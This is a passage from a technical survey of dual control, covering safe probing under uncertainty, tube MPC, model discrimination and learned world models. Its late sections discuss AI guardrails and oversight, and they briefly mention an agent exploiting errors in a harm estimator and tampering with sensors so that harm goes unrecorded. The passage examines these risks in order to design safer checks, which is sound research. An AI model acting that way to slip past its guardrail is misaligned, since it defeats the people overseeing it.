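With no data, the controller can toss a coin to choose between u = αx and u = −αx. One choice cancels the movement and the other doubles it to a distance of 2α|x|. Ignoring the disturbance, the expected square of the next state is 2α²x². If the controller always chose the same sign, the square would be 4α²x² in the worst case. Applying no input would give a smaller square, α²x², but would reveal nothing about the sign of b, whereas the coin toss provides information about it.

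Not knowing the signs still makes the guarantee much weaker. The best guarantee has γ = α + √(1 + α²), which is about 6.2 for α = 3. Starting from rest, the accumulated squared state can then be up to about 38 times the accumulated squared disturbance, while a controller that knew a and b could keep the two equal. Rantzer notes that two inequalities in the proof of the exploration result need further elaboration.

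This result does not contradict Ho's, because the two problems differ in the cost and in what is unknown. Rantzer adds up costs and averages over the controller's random choices, so later improvements can outweigh the cost of the coin toss, but random inputs do not lower the largest deviation that could actually occur. Ho assumes that the direction and strength of the input are known, so any transition from a sufficiently large state provides information about a. In Rantzer's problem, the controller must apply an input to learn the sign of b. If |a| > 1, the system is unstable without input, so the controller must eventually act without knowing which direction is right. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from accumulating costs and how much from the unknown sign.

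*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) extends the approach to systems with several states and one input, where the dynamics without control are known but the input's effect is not. It also adds a penalty on large inputs to the cost. One simulation used a two-state system with one stable and one unstable direction. The system started close to the stable direction, and the controller did nothing for the first three steps because exploration was not yet worthwhile. It then randomised its input for one step and quickly learned the effect. An optimal controller can therefore delay probing until it needs the information, even when probing is the only way to get it.

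### Features that favour each choice

The choice depends first on whether ordinary operation will provide the missing information. If only a is unknown in the scalar system, a disturbance large enough to be dangerous also makes a easier to identify, so waiting can be better. If the input's effect is unknown, or the controller has never tried an action, waiting may provide no useful data. For the same reason, a long record without problems is less trustworthy if the controller took the same safe action throughout.

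A long horizon favours probing when losses add up over time and the system stays constant long enough for the controller to use what it learns. In the risky-or-safe example, the benefit from one later step would not offset the loss from the first trial, but the benefit from two would. If a part might change again at any moment, the information could become useless before its benefits outweigh the loss from probing.

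The choice between caution and probing also depends on the assumed disturbances. When they are random and unrelated to the inputs, the controller can repeat a small probe and average out the noise. When they may respond to each input, as in Ho's example, they can cancel small probes and add to large ones. Planning for such disturbances is often pessimistic, but a designer who has only a hard bound on the disturbances cannot assume they will average out.

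Probing is both more valuable and more dangerous after an alarm. Heirung and colleagues report from simulations of chemical and biological reactors that active learning is especially beneficial after abrupt changes, such as a fault. Their controllers are probabilistic and allow a small chance of breaking the limits. Ho's penalty is also largest right after an alarm, because the surviving set is widest then. If breaking a limit would cause irreversible damage, the possible benefit cannot justify the risk, and the controller should consider only probes that stay within the limits under every surviving model.

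## Designing probes that stay safe under every survivor

A probe is safe if, under every surviving model, the system stays within its limits during the probe and the controller can keep it there afterwards. In the running example, disturbances are at most 1, the state limit is 6 and the input limit is 10. Suppose the state is 0 and a lies between 1.5 and 2. An input of 5 can take the state as far as 6, from which the controller can still bring it back, so 5 is the largest safe probe. A wider surviving set leaves less room to probe. If a could be as high as 3, the controller could recover only from states within 4.5 of zero, because at 4.5 the strongest input and the worst disturbance leave the state where it is, so the largest safe probe would be 3.5.

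### Persistent excitation as a constraint

One probe may reveal only one combination of the unknown parameters. Engineers therefore often require persistent excitation, which means that the recorded states and inputs keep varying in every direction that matters. Let φ(k) contain the quantities that multiply the unknown parameters at step k. If both a and the input strength b are unknown, φ(k) consists of x(k) and u(k). The condition is that over any N consecutive steps,

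Σ φ(k)φ(k)ᵀ ⪰ εI

for some fixed ε above zero. Equivalently, for every vector d of length 1, the squares of dᵀφ(k) add up to at least ε.

The two transitions from the earlier example, with x = 4, u = −2 and then x = 5, u = −8.75, give ε = 5.4. If the controller had used the same ratio of input to state both times, ε would have been zero. ε also limits the size of the surviving set. If two survivors differ by a vector e, each transition requires |φ(k)ᵀe| ≤ 2, because both models fit the same measurement with a disturbance of at most 1. Adding the squares gives |e| ≤ 2√(N/ε), which is 1.22 here. The survivors actually form a parallelogram whose longer diagonal is 1.12.

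The persistent excitation condition is hard for a planner to handle because it excludes small inputs instead of large ones. For example, requiring u² ≥ 4 allows inputs of at least 2 or at most −2 but nothing in between, so the permitted set is not convex. Hernandez and Trodden (2015), in *Persistently Exciting Tube MPC*, also point out that a constant input violates the condition, so a controller cannot hold a system steady while continuing to excite it.

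Lu and Cannon (2022), in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Persistent Excitation Conditions*, build the condition into a tube controller. At each step, the controller does the following:

1. It shifts the previous plan forward by one step and fills the gap at the end with a small random input.
2. It calculates how much excitation this reference plan would provide, including recent measurements, for the states in the tube.
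3. It replaces the excitation condition with a linear approximation around the reference plan.
4. It looks for the cheapest plan that satisfies the tube constraints and provides at least as much approximate excitation as the reference.
5. It checks the original condition at randomly sampled states in the tube, and uses the reference plan if the new one fails.

The approximation in the third step is conservative. If the reference input is 2, it replaces u² with 4u − 4, which is never larger than u². The condition u² ≥ 4 then becomes 4u − 4 ≥ 4, or u ≥ 2, which is convex and keeps one of the two permitted ranges. *Adaptive robust predictive control with sample-based persistent excitation* (2022) also puts a bounded random signal at the end of the plan, where the terminal set leaves room for it.

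Lu and Cannon's method always has a valid plan if the first problem has a solution and the surviving set never grows. If disturbances are independent and keep coming close to their limits, as is usually assumed, the set converges to the true parameters with probability 1. Like the earlier tube controllers, the method needs a single gain that works for every model in the initial set, so an alarm that widens the set can void the guarantee.

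The excitation constraints brought little benefit in a simulation with two states and three unknown parameters. Lu and Cannon ran their tube controller with and without the constraints under identical disturbances. After 500 steps, the surviving set had 15.5 per cent of its original volume with the constraints and 17.5 per cent without them, and the constraints improved the control objective by 2.2 per cent. Ordinary operation had therefore provided most of the information. The sampling check took 3.8 seconds per step, while the controller without the constraints took less than 0.1 seconds in total. With or without the constraints, the average excitation was several thousand times the level the theorem guarantees, so the theorem is of little use for predicting how fast the set will shrink.

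### Reserving part of the input range

A simpler design splits the input into a regulating part and a probe, each with its own range. Hernandez and Trodden treat the probe as one more bounded disturbance when they build the tube. The planner chooses the regulating input from the remaining range, then adds a probe that keeps the recent sequence of probes exciting. Once the controller has an exciting sequence, a valid probe always exists, because the controller can repeat the probe about to drop out of the window. Before choosing a different probe, it checks that it can continue the sequence over the next few steps.

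In the running example, with a between 1.5 and 2, reserving inputs of up to 0.5 for probes lowers the highest centre that the tube can hold from 3.5 to 3. The reservation can be more dangerous when regulation requires the whole input range. If a could be 3 and the state is 4, using the full range brings the worst next state down to 3. Reserving 0.5 keeps the worst next state at 4, because the regulating input is 0.5 weaker and the probe may push up to 0.5 in the wrong direction. With a larger reservation, the state could grow unless the controller stopped probing.

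The designer must supply a bound on the error of every model the estimator might produce, and the limits must leave room for this error and the probe. The feedback may also cancel the probe before it reaches the total input. Hernandez and Trodden assume the chosen gain prevents this, and support this assumption with simulations. In their two-state simulation, a probe of at most 5 per cent of the input limit reduced parameter errors of up to 82 per cent to almost zero within six steps. But there was no noise, so a few varied measurements were enough to solve for the parameters exactly. A later version, *Stabilizing predictive control with persistence of excitation for constrained linear systems* (2018), also treats regulation and excitation separately, but Lu and Cannon note that it cannot adapt the model while the system runs.

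*Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (Mulagaleti and Bemporad, 2026) makes the reserved share an explicit setting, β. The model has 42 parameters, including those of a small neural network that blends three linear models. A Kalman filter updates the parameter estimate by combining predictions with measurements. The planner builds a tube for the current estimate using a share 1 − β of the input range, then tries 20 random probes within the remaining β and applies the one that excites the system most. The filter can choose a new estimate only if the old plan still works under it.

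The test system was two masses connected by nonlinear springs. The controller pushed the first mass to make the second mass's position follow a changing target. The table gives averages over ten random targets, each lasting 5,000 steps.

| Controller | Tracking cost | Constraint violation | Final model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model updates | 390 | 0.15 | 0.198 |
| Updates, no probes | 350 | 1.16 | 0.045 |
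| Updates, β = 0.1 | 308 | 3.67 | 0.009 |
| Updates, β = 0.2 | 244 | 0.93 | 0.007 |
| Updates, β = 0.3 | 204 | 0.18 | 0.006 |

The violation column is the sum of the squared distances by which the position exceeded its limits. At β = 0.3, tracking cost was 42 per cent lower than with passive updates, and violations were much smaller. At β = 0.1, violations were about three times larger, which Mulagaleti and Bemporad attribute to probes that pushed the system past its limits before the model had improved. Violations also varied greatly between targets, with standard deviations about as large as the averages. Above β = 0.3, the controller no longer had enough input to follow the target.

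The paper's guarantee covers only the estimated model, so these violations do not contradict it. The tube allows for the probe but not for the difference between the estimate and the real system. A controller that had to stay safe under every survivor would need a wider tube, and might not have been able to use β = 0.3 at the start. The experiment therefore supports probing as a way to improve tracking, but not as a way to learn safely while the model is still poor.

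### Rewarding predicted shrinkage

Excitation is only an indirect measure of progress, because a varied input may provide information that the controller already has. A planner can instead use the current surviving set and the disturbance bound to predict how much a planned path would shrink the set. It can then subtract a reward for the predicted shrinkage from the objective it minimizes. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, make this prediction by stacking the planned φ vectors as the rows of a matrix A. Two parameter vectors that differ by e can both fit the resulting data only if no entry of Ae exceeds twice the disturbance bound in absolute value. A linear program then finds how large e can be in any chosen direction.

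In the running example, two survivors can differ by at most 0.4 after a transition from x = 5. Naveed and colleagues use 0.8 as the predicted width because they allow for errors of up to 0.4 on both sides of the true value. This bound is valid but needlessly loose. If the current interval is 0.5 wide, their formula predicts no improvement, although the transition would leave an interval of at most 0.4.

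The predicted narrowing also depends on whether the disturbance adds to the planned probe or offsets it. Suppose the state is 0 and a lies between 1.5 and 2. The largest safe probe, 5, takes the state to somewhere between 4 and 6. From 4, the next transition leaves a window for a that is 0.5 wide, the same as the current interval, so no safe probe can guarantee any narrowing. A planner that assumed zero disturbance during the probe would expect a width of at most 0.4. If a lies between 1.5 and 3 instead, the safe probe of 3.5 is smaller but guarantees that the width falls from 1.5 to at most 0.8.

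The reward does not enforce safety, so the planner still has to apply the tube constraints. It also needs a weight to trade off shrinkage against task performance. Naveed and colleagues point out that too large a weight hurts task performance and too small a weight suppresses exploration, and they replace the weight with a budget for the whole task.

### The gatekeeper framework

The framework of Naveed and colleagues makes the controller justify each exploratory path before using it. The designer supplies safe limits, a range for the unknown parameters, a disturbance bound and a budget B. At each planning time, the controller carries out these steps:

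1. **Backup.** It plans a path from the current state to the end of the task and surrounds it with a tube that covers every surviving model. This path is safe, but it does not try to learn anything.
2. **Candidates.** For several durations, it computes a path that trades task cost against excitation and ends at the point on the backup path planned for that time. These paths may be unsafe at this stage.
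3. **Tube check.** It builds a tube around each candidate for all surviving parameters and permitted disturbances. It rejects the candidate if any part of the tube leaves the safe region or if the required inputs exceed their limits.
4. **Budget check.** It keeps a candidate only if J_spent + J_backup + ΔJ ≤ B. These terms are the cost so far, the cost of finishing on the backup path and the extra cost of the detour.
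5. **Choice.** It scores the remaining candidates by e^(−λT) Δw, where Δw is the predicted reduction in the average width of the surviving set, T is the duration and λ sets the preference for learning early. It follows the candidate with the highest score, or a short section of the backup path if none remains.
6. **Return.** When the detour ends, it removes the parameters that the new data exclude, plans a new backup path and starts again.

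The controller therefore knows how it will return before it leaves the backup path. Naveed and colleagues prove that the system stays safe and within budget if the first backup path is within budget and the system stays inside each tube. They also assume that a smaller surviving set never makes the backup path use more of the budget. This is plausible if the planner finds the best path every time, but a nonlinear solver may stop at a worse one. The assumption also doesn't cover the case where an alarm enlarges the set.

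The conditions put the planned endpoint of the detour on the backup path, but the true state could be anywhere in the tube around that endpoint. If this tube is wider than the backup tube, the system may arrive outside the region that the old backup protects. An implementation should therefore also check that the detour's tube fits inside the backup tube, or that a new backup exists from every possible arrival point.

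Naveed and colleagues tested the framework on simulated four-rotor drones with unknown air resistance. The baseline followed the conservative backup path throughout and did not update its model. The budget was 110 per cent of the baseline's cost.

| Unknown parameters | Reduction in width | Cost relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One drag coefficient | 88% | 82.5% |
| Two drag coefficients | 34% and 88.8% | 81.3% |

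In the first test, one six-second detour achieved the reduction. In the second, the drone flew through a narrow corridor, where the tube check rejected many candidates, so the controller learned much less about one of the coefficients. Better models allowed less cautious flight, which saved more than the detours added. Because the baseline did not learn even from ordinary flight data, the tests do not show how much of the improvement came from probing. Naveed and colleagues do not report how often constraints were violated, so the evidence for safety is mainly the proof.

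Planning a backup path took 0.1 to 1 second, and each candidate took a few hundred milliseconds, which may be too long for a drone that has just lost a rotor. The framework suits situations where a safe backup already exists and the controller has time to look for a better one.

### Inputs that separate two models

Sometimes the controller only has to find out which of a few models is true. Active model discrimination chooses an input after which no measurement could fit more than one of them. Suppose the controller knows that a is 1.2, but a fault may have halved the strength of its actuator:

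x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), where b is 1 or 0.5

The two models predict next states that differ by 0.5|u|, and the disturbance can shift each prediction by up to 1 in either direction. The predicted ranges are therefore separate only if the difference exceeds 2, which requires |u| > 4. From x = 0, an input of 4.1 leads to a state between 3.1 and 5.1 at full strength and between 1.05 and 3.05 at half strength. These ranges don't overlap, so any measurement of the next state excludes one of the models.

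Both ranges lie within the state limit of 6, so the probe is safe. With a limit of 4, the probe would be unsafe because the next state could be 5.1. The largest permitted input from rest would then be 3, which cannot guarantee separation in one step.

With more models, the input has to separate every pair. The ten patient models in the anaesthesia example would form 45 pairs. Over several steps, the planner must also choose inputs for which no two permitted disturbance sequences could make different models produce the same measurements. If it succeeds, at most one model remains. That model is correct if the true one was on the list and the disturbance bound holds. The method fails if two models respond identically to every safe input. It also cannot separate all the values in a continuous range, because neighbouring values always predict overlapping results. The designer can instead divide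 the range into groups that need different controllers and leave gaps between the groups.

### Branching on what the controller will learn

A state limit of 4 does not rule out separation over two steps. An input of 3 from rest leads to a state between 2 and 4 at full strength and between 0.5 and 2.5 at half strength. The controller can prepare a different response for each result:

| Next state | Models that remain | Response |
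|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Half strength | Control with b = 0.5 |
| 2 to 2.5 | Both | Apply −4.1 |
| Above 2.5 | Full strength | Control with b = 1 |

From x = 2, the input of −4.1 leads to a state between −2.7 and −0.7 at full strength and between −0.65 and 1.35 at half strength. These ranges don't overlap, and both are well inside the limit. The second probe can be larger than the first because it pushes the state back through zero instead of away from it.

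Arcari, Hewing and colleagues (2020) use a tree of this kind in *Dual Stochastic MPC for Systems with Parametric and Structural Uncertainty* to plan when models have probabilities. In the first part of the plan, each branch represents a possible measurement, and the planner updates its beliefs about the models and parameters along that branch. In the second part, it stops updating them and chooses a sequence of inputs for each branch, based on what would be known by then. Because the planner optimises both parts together, it favours a probe when the resulting knowledge would lower later costs, without needing a separate reward for information.

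Unlike the multi-stage controller described earlier, this one also has branches for measurements that don't determine which model is correct. It needs probabilities for the models and disturbances, and its tree also grows quickly with each step.

A tree built from sampled results may also omit the disturbance that causes a violation. Naveed and colleagues list Arcari and colleagues' method among those that explore without guaranteeing that the constraints hold. A designer could add that guarantee by requiring the first input to be safe under every survivor and every permitted disturbance, and by keeping a safe continuation ready for results the tree omits.

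### When no safe input separates the models

In the actuator example, a state limit of 2 rules out guaranteed separation over any number of steps. To keep the state within the limit if the actuator is at full strength, the input's magnitude can never exceed 1 + 1.2|x|, which is at most 3.4, but guaranteed separation requires more than 4. So at every step, some permitted disturbance can produce a measurement that fits both models.

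The controller can still wait for informative disturbances. The rule u = −1.6x keeps the state within the limit under both models. At x = 1, the rule gives u = −1.6, and the two predicted ranges, each 2 wide, overlap by 1.2. If the disturbance is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, this step has a 40 per cent chance of excluding the wrong model.

Lu and Cannon prove more generally that ordinary feedback under random disturbances provides persistent excitation if the disturbances can move the state in every direction and different parameters always produce different behaviour under the feedback rule. The actuator example meets the second requirement because a is known. If a were also unknown, waiting under this fixed rule would never separate a from b, as in the earlier two-parameter example. The result also does not cover disturbances that respond to the controller's inputs.

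The controller can also move the system to an operating region with more room before probing. Hernandez and Trodden describe an earlier method that steers the state into a region where the controller can safely apply exciting inputs without leaving it. According to Lu and Cannon, that method works only for linear systems that are stable without control, and a suitable region does not always exist. The path to the region must also be safe under every surviving model. For example, a vehicle could test its brakes on an empty stretch of road if it can get there without relying on full braking.

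Extra sensing can reduce the size of the probe. If a gauge measured each disturbance to within 0.2 after it occurred, the controller would need an input of just over 0.8 to distinguish the two actuator models. The state limit of 2 allows inputs of up to 1 from rest, so the probe would be safe. A sensor on the actuator might distinguish the models during normal operation, without a probe.

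## Learned world models and agents that act on their worst plausible hypothesis

The safe probes above need an engineer to supply the form of the system's equations and a hard limit on the disturbance. A neural network that has learned to predict a robot's camera images comes with neither. It may have millions of weights with no physical meaning, many settings of those weights fit the training data about equally well, and nobody knows the largest error the network could make.

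### Deciding which learned models survive

A learned network mispredicts almost every measurement by some amount, so a small disturbance bound would falsify every candidate at once. A bound large enough to cover a network's worst errors would falsify almost none and make the plans very cautious.

Conformal prediction is a statistical substitute for the bound. An engineer records a network's errors on, say, 99 new cases and takes the 95th smallest as the limit. If the next case comes from the same source, the chance that its error exceeds the limit is at most 5 per cent. A shift in the environment breaks that condition. The planner in *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a version that tolerates some mismatch, together with artificial data that a generative model produces for the changed conditions. The planner stayed reliably safe in a simulator, but its guarantee is probabilistic and holds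 only if the artificial data resemble the new environment closely enough.

A Bayesian planner gives each model a weight instead of a verdict:

P(model | data) ∝ P(model) × (probability of the data under the model)

If a model gives each of ten observations half the probability that a rival gives, its likelihood ends up 1,024 times smaller than the rival's. As with uncertain transition probabilities, the planner needs a cut-off for which models to consider, and a model that falls below it can return if later data favour it.

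The hard test still works when the learned models are short programs. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), an agent writes its hypotheses in Python, rechecks them against all recorded transitions after each batch of actions, and then plans with them or probes competing explanations. The environments are deterministic, so noise cannot explain a wrong prediction. In *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a language agent keeps several explanations of a failure and tests each with a diagnostic command in a temporary copy of the environment, so a bad probe does not harm the original. It then classifies the evidence for each explanation as consistent, insufficient or contradicted, and this determines whether it may attempt the repair.

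### Ensembles as surviving sets

A deep ensemble is the usual stand-in for a surviving set of neural networks: a handful of networks of the same design, trained separately from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. Suppose five networks predict that a robot will stop 12, 11, 10, 9 and 1 cm from a ledge, and the robot needs a margin of 5 cm. A planner that uses the average prediction, 8.6 cm, accepts the action, but a planner that treats every network as a survivor rejects it because one network predicts a stop at 1 cm.

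The survey *World Models* (2026) describes several older ways to use an ensemble or a set of plausible models. PETS (2018) simulates each plan with different ensemble members and averages over them. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward in proportion to the ensemble's uncertainty. RAMBO trains a model to make the policy perform as badly as possible while keeping the model plausible, which is close to a robust MDP. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) used an ensemble to keep a robot away from situations that its world model had not been trained on.

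An ensemble contains only the few models that training found, not the full surviving set. The difference matters most where data are missing. In the scalar system with unknown a and b, data collected under the rule u = −2x determine only a − 2b. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a linear model's starting values only in the direction that the data constrain, so each ensemble member keeps its random starting value in the other direction. If those values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the members' predictions for an input of 5 from rest have a standard deviation of about 0.22. Starting values ten times as spread out would make the disagreement ten times as large with the same data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows that in such cases disagreement can be too small or too large by any factor, depending on a training setting.

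Ensemble members can also share an error in regions that the data cover. *Position* (2025) describes a case where regularisation, a preference for simple solutions during training, pulls every network towards the same wrong curve. Because the networks agree, the ensemble reports little uncertainty about the model and attributes the error to noise. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, gives the same warning about highly correlated members.

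*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that, even with independently trained members, an ensemble for a robotic world model was 5.2 times overconfident when predicting 100 steps ahead. Its intervals should have contained the true value 68 per cent of the time but did so 15 per cent of the time. The original ensemble, whose members shared part of their network, was about twice as overconfident.

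If disagreement at least indicated where the errors were largest, an engineer could widen the intervals. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested this with five networks trained from different random seeds. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 near the data a task policy would produce, but only 0.03 for random behaviour. A controller that probes after an alarm leaves its usual behaviour, so disagreement may be least informative during probing, when the controller most needs it.

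### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, studied what worst-case planning could achieve if computing power were unlimited. Their agent starts with a countable list of world models, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it ranks the models by probability and adds them to a set from the top until their total exceeds a chosen level β. It then finds the policy

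argmax over π of [ min over ν in the set of V(π, ν) ]

where V(π, ν) is the discounted reward that policy π would earn under model ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the models have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. With β = 0.9, the agent keeps the first three. If a shortcut is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under them and a longer route is worth 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the agent takes the longer route because its worst value is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the shortcut. With β = 0.75, the agent keeps only the first two models and takes the shortcut.

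Such an agent has little reason to explore, so it can hand individual steps to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. To decide when, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. It defers if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. In the example, it might draw the first world model and a mentor who takes the shortcut. The mentor would then earn 0.9, compared with the agent's worst-case value of 0.4. If the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent has a 25 per cent chance of deferring. It always defers when its worst-case value is zero.

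Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring approaches zero. The safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened, such as a particular kind of accident. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

the agent never causes E for the first time. Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world model μ. The constant c_E is the prior probability of a second model, μ_E, divided by w(μ). The model μ_E makes the same predictions as μ until E happens, after which it predicts zero reward forever.

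Until E happens, no observation can favour μ over μ_E, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If β is high enough to keep μ_E in the set, any policy about to cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The designers don't have to define E, or even think of it, as long as the model class includes μ_E.

The required β can be extreme. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.1, keeping the risk below 5 per cent requires a β of 0.99995. Letting the mentor act first can raise the probability of μ, and if it reaches 0.8, a β of 0.996 is enough. Cohen writes in a forum post about the design that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that he is unsure how useful the agent would be at a safe setting.

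The theorem can cover a broken part, because a model may depend on the whole history. The class can include a model in which the actuator fails at step 100, and until that step it makes the same predictions as the model without the failure. But the true model must be in the class from the start, and a failure at one particular time may have a tiny prior probability, which pushes β even closer to 1. The theorem does not protect against an accident that has already happened once, and it does not rule out the mentor causing one. The performance results also have no time limit, so the agent could depend on its mentor for longer than anyone is willing to help. Cohen and Hutter present a practical algorithm only for very simple model classes.

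### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar set of models, called theories, to check actions that another system proposes. Each theory gives a probability that the proposed action causes harm, and a guardrail rejects the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a limit C.

The guardrail keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. With the five probabilities above and α = 0.1, it keeps the first three. If those three theories predict a risk of harm of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.3, the guardrail uses 0.3 and blocks the action at a limit of 0.1. If the other two theories predict a risk of 0.01, a guardrail that averaged over all five would get about 0.05 and allow the action.

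Misleading data can lower the posterior probability of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues show that the chance of its ever falling below δ times its prior probability is at most δ. They conclude that if α is less than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ max over the kept theories of P(harm)

at every step and for every action. This holds even when a controller chooses its actions in response to earlier data. A simpler result for independent data multiplies each theory's posterior by its predicted harm and uses the theory with the largest product. This theory's harm probability is an upper bound after enough data, but the result does not specify how much is enough.

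In the experiment, Bengio and colleagues compared guardrails over 10,000 games, each offering ten actions. Each action had a known list of ten random digits, each 0 or 1, and its average reward was the number of positions where both this list and a hidden one contained a 1. Each reward also included normally distributed noise. A game lasted up to 25 steps, but it "exploded" and ended if a reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, few enough to calculate every posterior probability exactly.

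With α close to 0, the worst-case guardrail rejected almost everything, so both explosions and rewards were low. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. A guardrail that knew the hidden list allowed almost no explosions when C was small enough, and generally led to more reward than the averaging guardrail. At C = 0.1, even this guardrail often failed, because a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

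For 95 per cent confidence in this game, the theorem requires an α below about 0.00005, where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The experiment shows the trade-off but gives little reason to prefer the worst-case guardrail at settings where the agent can still act. The test was also favourable because the true hypothesis was always among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues list efficient posterior estimation, excessive caution and errors in a learned estimator as open problems. An agent might learn to propose actions that exploit those errors.

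Data that record only reported harm create another difficulty. One theory may predict actual harm and another the harm that sensors record, and the two agree as long as the sensors work. Data cannot distinguish them until the sensors first fail, but a small enough α is likely to keep both. If the specification counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt.

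### Uncertainty in guaranteed safe AI

Both designs could supply parts of the systems that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. In these systems, a verifier checks an AI system's behaviour against a safety specification, using a world model to predict the consequences. The world model has to cover uncertainty both with known probabilities (Bayesian) and without them (Knightian).

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building the world model on a scale from 0 to 5. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, because learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. Level 2 uses machine learning to generate causal models that people can test against models from the scientific literature, and at level 3 human experts fully audit the models. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws. Level 5 uses no world model and requires the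 specification to hold in every possible world.

For learned models, one recommendation is to infer a distribution over theories instead of training one network. Exact Bayesian inference is usually too slow, but neural networks or repeated sampling can approximate it, with errors that shrink as computation increases. People's behaviour may be impossible to predict both accurately and transparently, so the world model can specify a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then check the specification for each one. A designer can mix levels of strictness, for example by using strict physical models for the sensors and a looser set of possible behaviours for the users.

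Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions, and a world model makes them explicit. They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate enough world models must be possible. This second reply is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to cover every relevant way a plan could cause harm.

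### Experiments after a shift

In *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested planners while a hidden fault rotated their commands by up to 45 degrees or scaled them by factors between 0.5 and 1.25. The planners used a frozen world model, a network whose weights stay fixed, to push a block (PushT) or move a cube (Cube) to a goal. The team's method, ACTUS, uses this same network to predict what the camera would have shown if each possible fault had altered the command. The candidates therefore differ in only four unknown numbers for PushT and six for Cube, much like the parameter sets in earlier sections.

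ACTUS keeps only the part of the prediction error that such a fault could have produced. The total error can be misleading because a weakened actuator moves the robot less, which can make the network's predictions more accurate. When the part it keeps crosses an alarm threshold, ACTUS estimates the fault that best explains the data and applies the inverse of that fault to each planned command.

The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over 30 random faults for PushT and 15 for Cube.

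| Planner | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 87 | 52 |
| Fault present, planner ignores it | 65 | 38 |
| Robust planning over all possible faults | 53 | 29 |
| Best method that retrains the network (JEPA-TTT) | 67 | 39 |
| ACTUS | 86 | 43 |
| Planner told the true fault after the first block of actions | 86 | 44 |

Robust planning did worse than ignoring the fault. This planner never used the data to narrow the range of faults, so the result is evidence against planning for the whole original range, but not against planning for the faults that remain plausible. Li and colleagues cite PETS for this baseline, so the planner may also have averaged over the faults instead of preparing for the worst one.

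The test favoured ACTUS because the faults came from the family it assumes and because it pooled data from 50 simultaneous episodes with the same fault. When a single robot ran Cube episodes one after another, ACTUS achieved 86 per cent of the possible gain within sixteen episodes. On a real robot arm with a base joint 10 degrees out of place, an error that the joint sensors could not detect, it reduced the median reach error from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about as low as the arm's normal variation allowed.

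The retraining methods make fewer assumptions about what changed, but they may need more data. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) reports that prediction error fell by 83 per cent after 500 episodes in a changed environment. *AdaJEPA* (2026) updates the last layers of its network every time the planner replans, and was designed for changes in shape, physics and maze layout. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) adapts the model optimistically rather than pessimistically. In the test by Li and colleagues, the last two methods did worse than ignoring the fault, possibly because they had to adjust 2.6 million weights using only a few transitions.

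All these methods continue with one corrected or retrained model. In contrast, *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that keeps a probability for every combination of current state and possible shift. The paper proves that a standard family of exact planning methods still applies. This result is theoretical, and the planner averages over the possibilities instead of planning for the worst one. Few experiments seem to test agents that respond to a shift by planning for the worst of several separately trained networks.

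### Asking a person instead of probing

A person who knows what changed can save the controller from finding out by trial. In the risky-or-safe example, a controller that knew the success probability from the start would average a total of 50 over ten steps. The best probing plan averages 37.9, so a reliable answer adds up to 12.1. If the person is right only 80 per cent of the time, following the advice still averages 41, so the answer adds at least 3.1.

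A strict maximin controller would not accept even a small loss to learn the answer, for the same reason that it never tries the risky action. Cohen and Hutter therefore base the decision to defer on randomly drawn models instead of the worst one.

Asking a person also takes time. In the scalar system with a = 2, even without disturbances, a state of 5 would grow to 5,120 if the controller applied no input while waiting ten steps for a reply. The controller can wait only if it has a holding action that is safe under every surviving model. People also become tired or unavailable, and frequent questions may lead them to approve requests without checking.

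A mentor who was safe before the fault may not be safe after it. An experienced operator might use the old braking distance on a vehicle with worn brakes, and the operator rather than the controller would then be taking the risk that produces the data. Cohen and Hutter note that people who only watch and intervene may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never have carried out themselves. It can therefore be safer for the mentor to choose the action than to approve the agent's choice.

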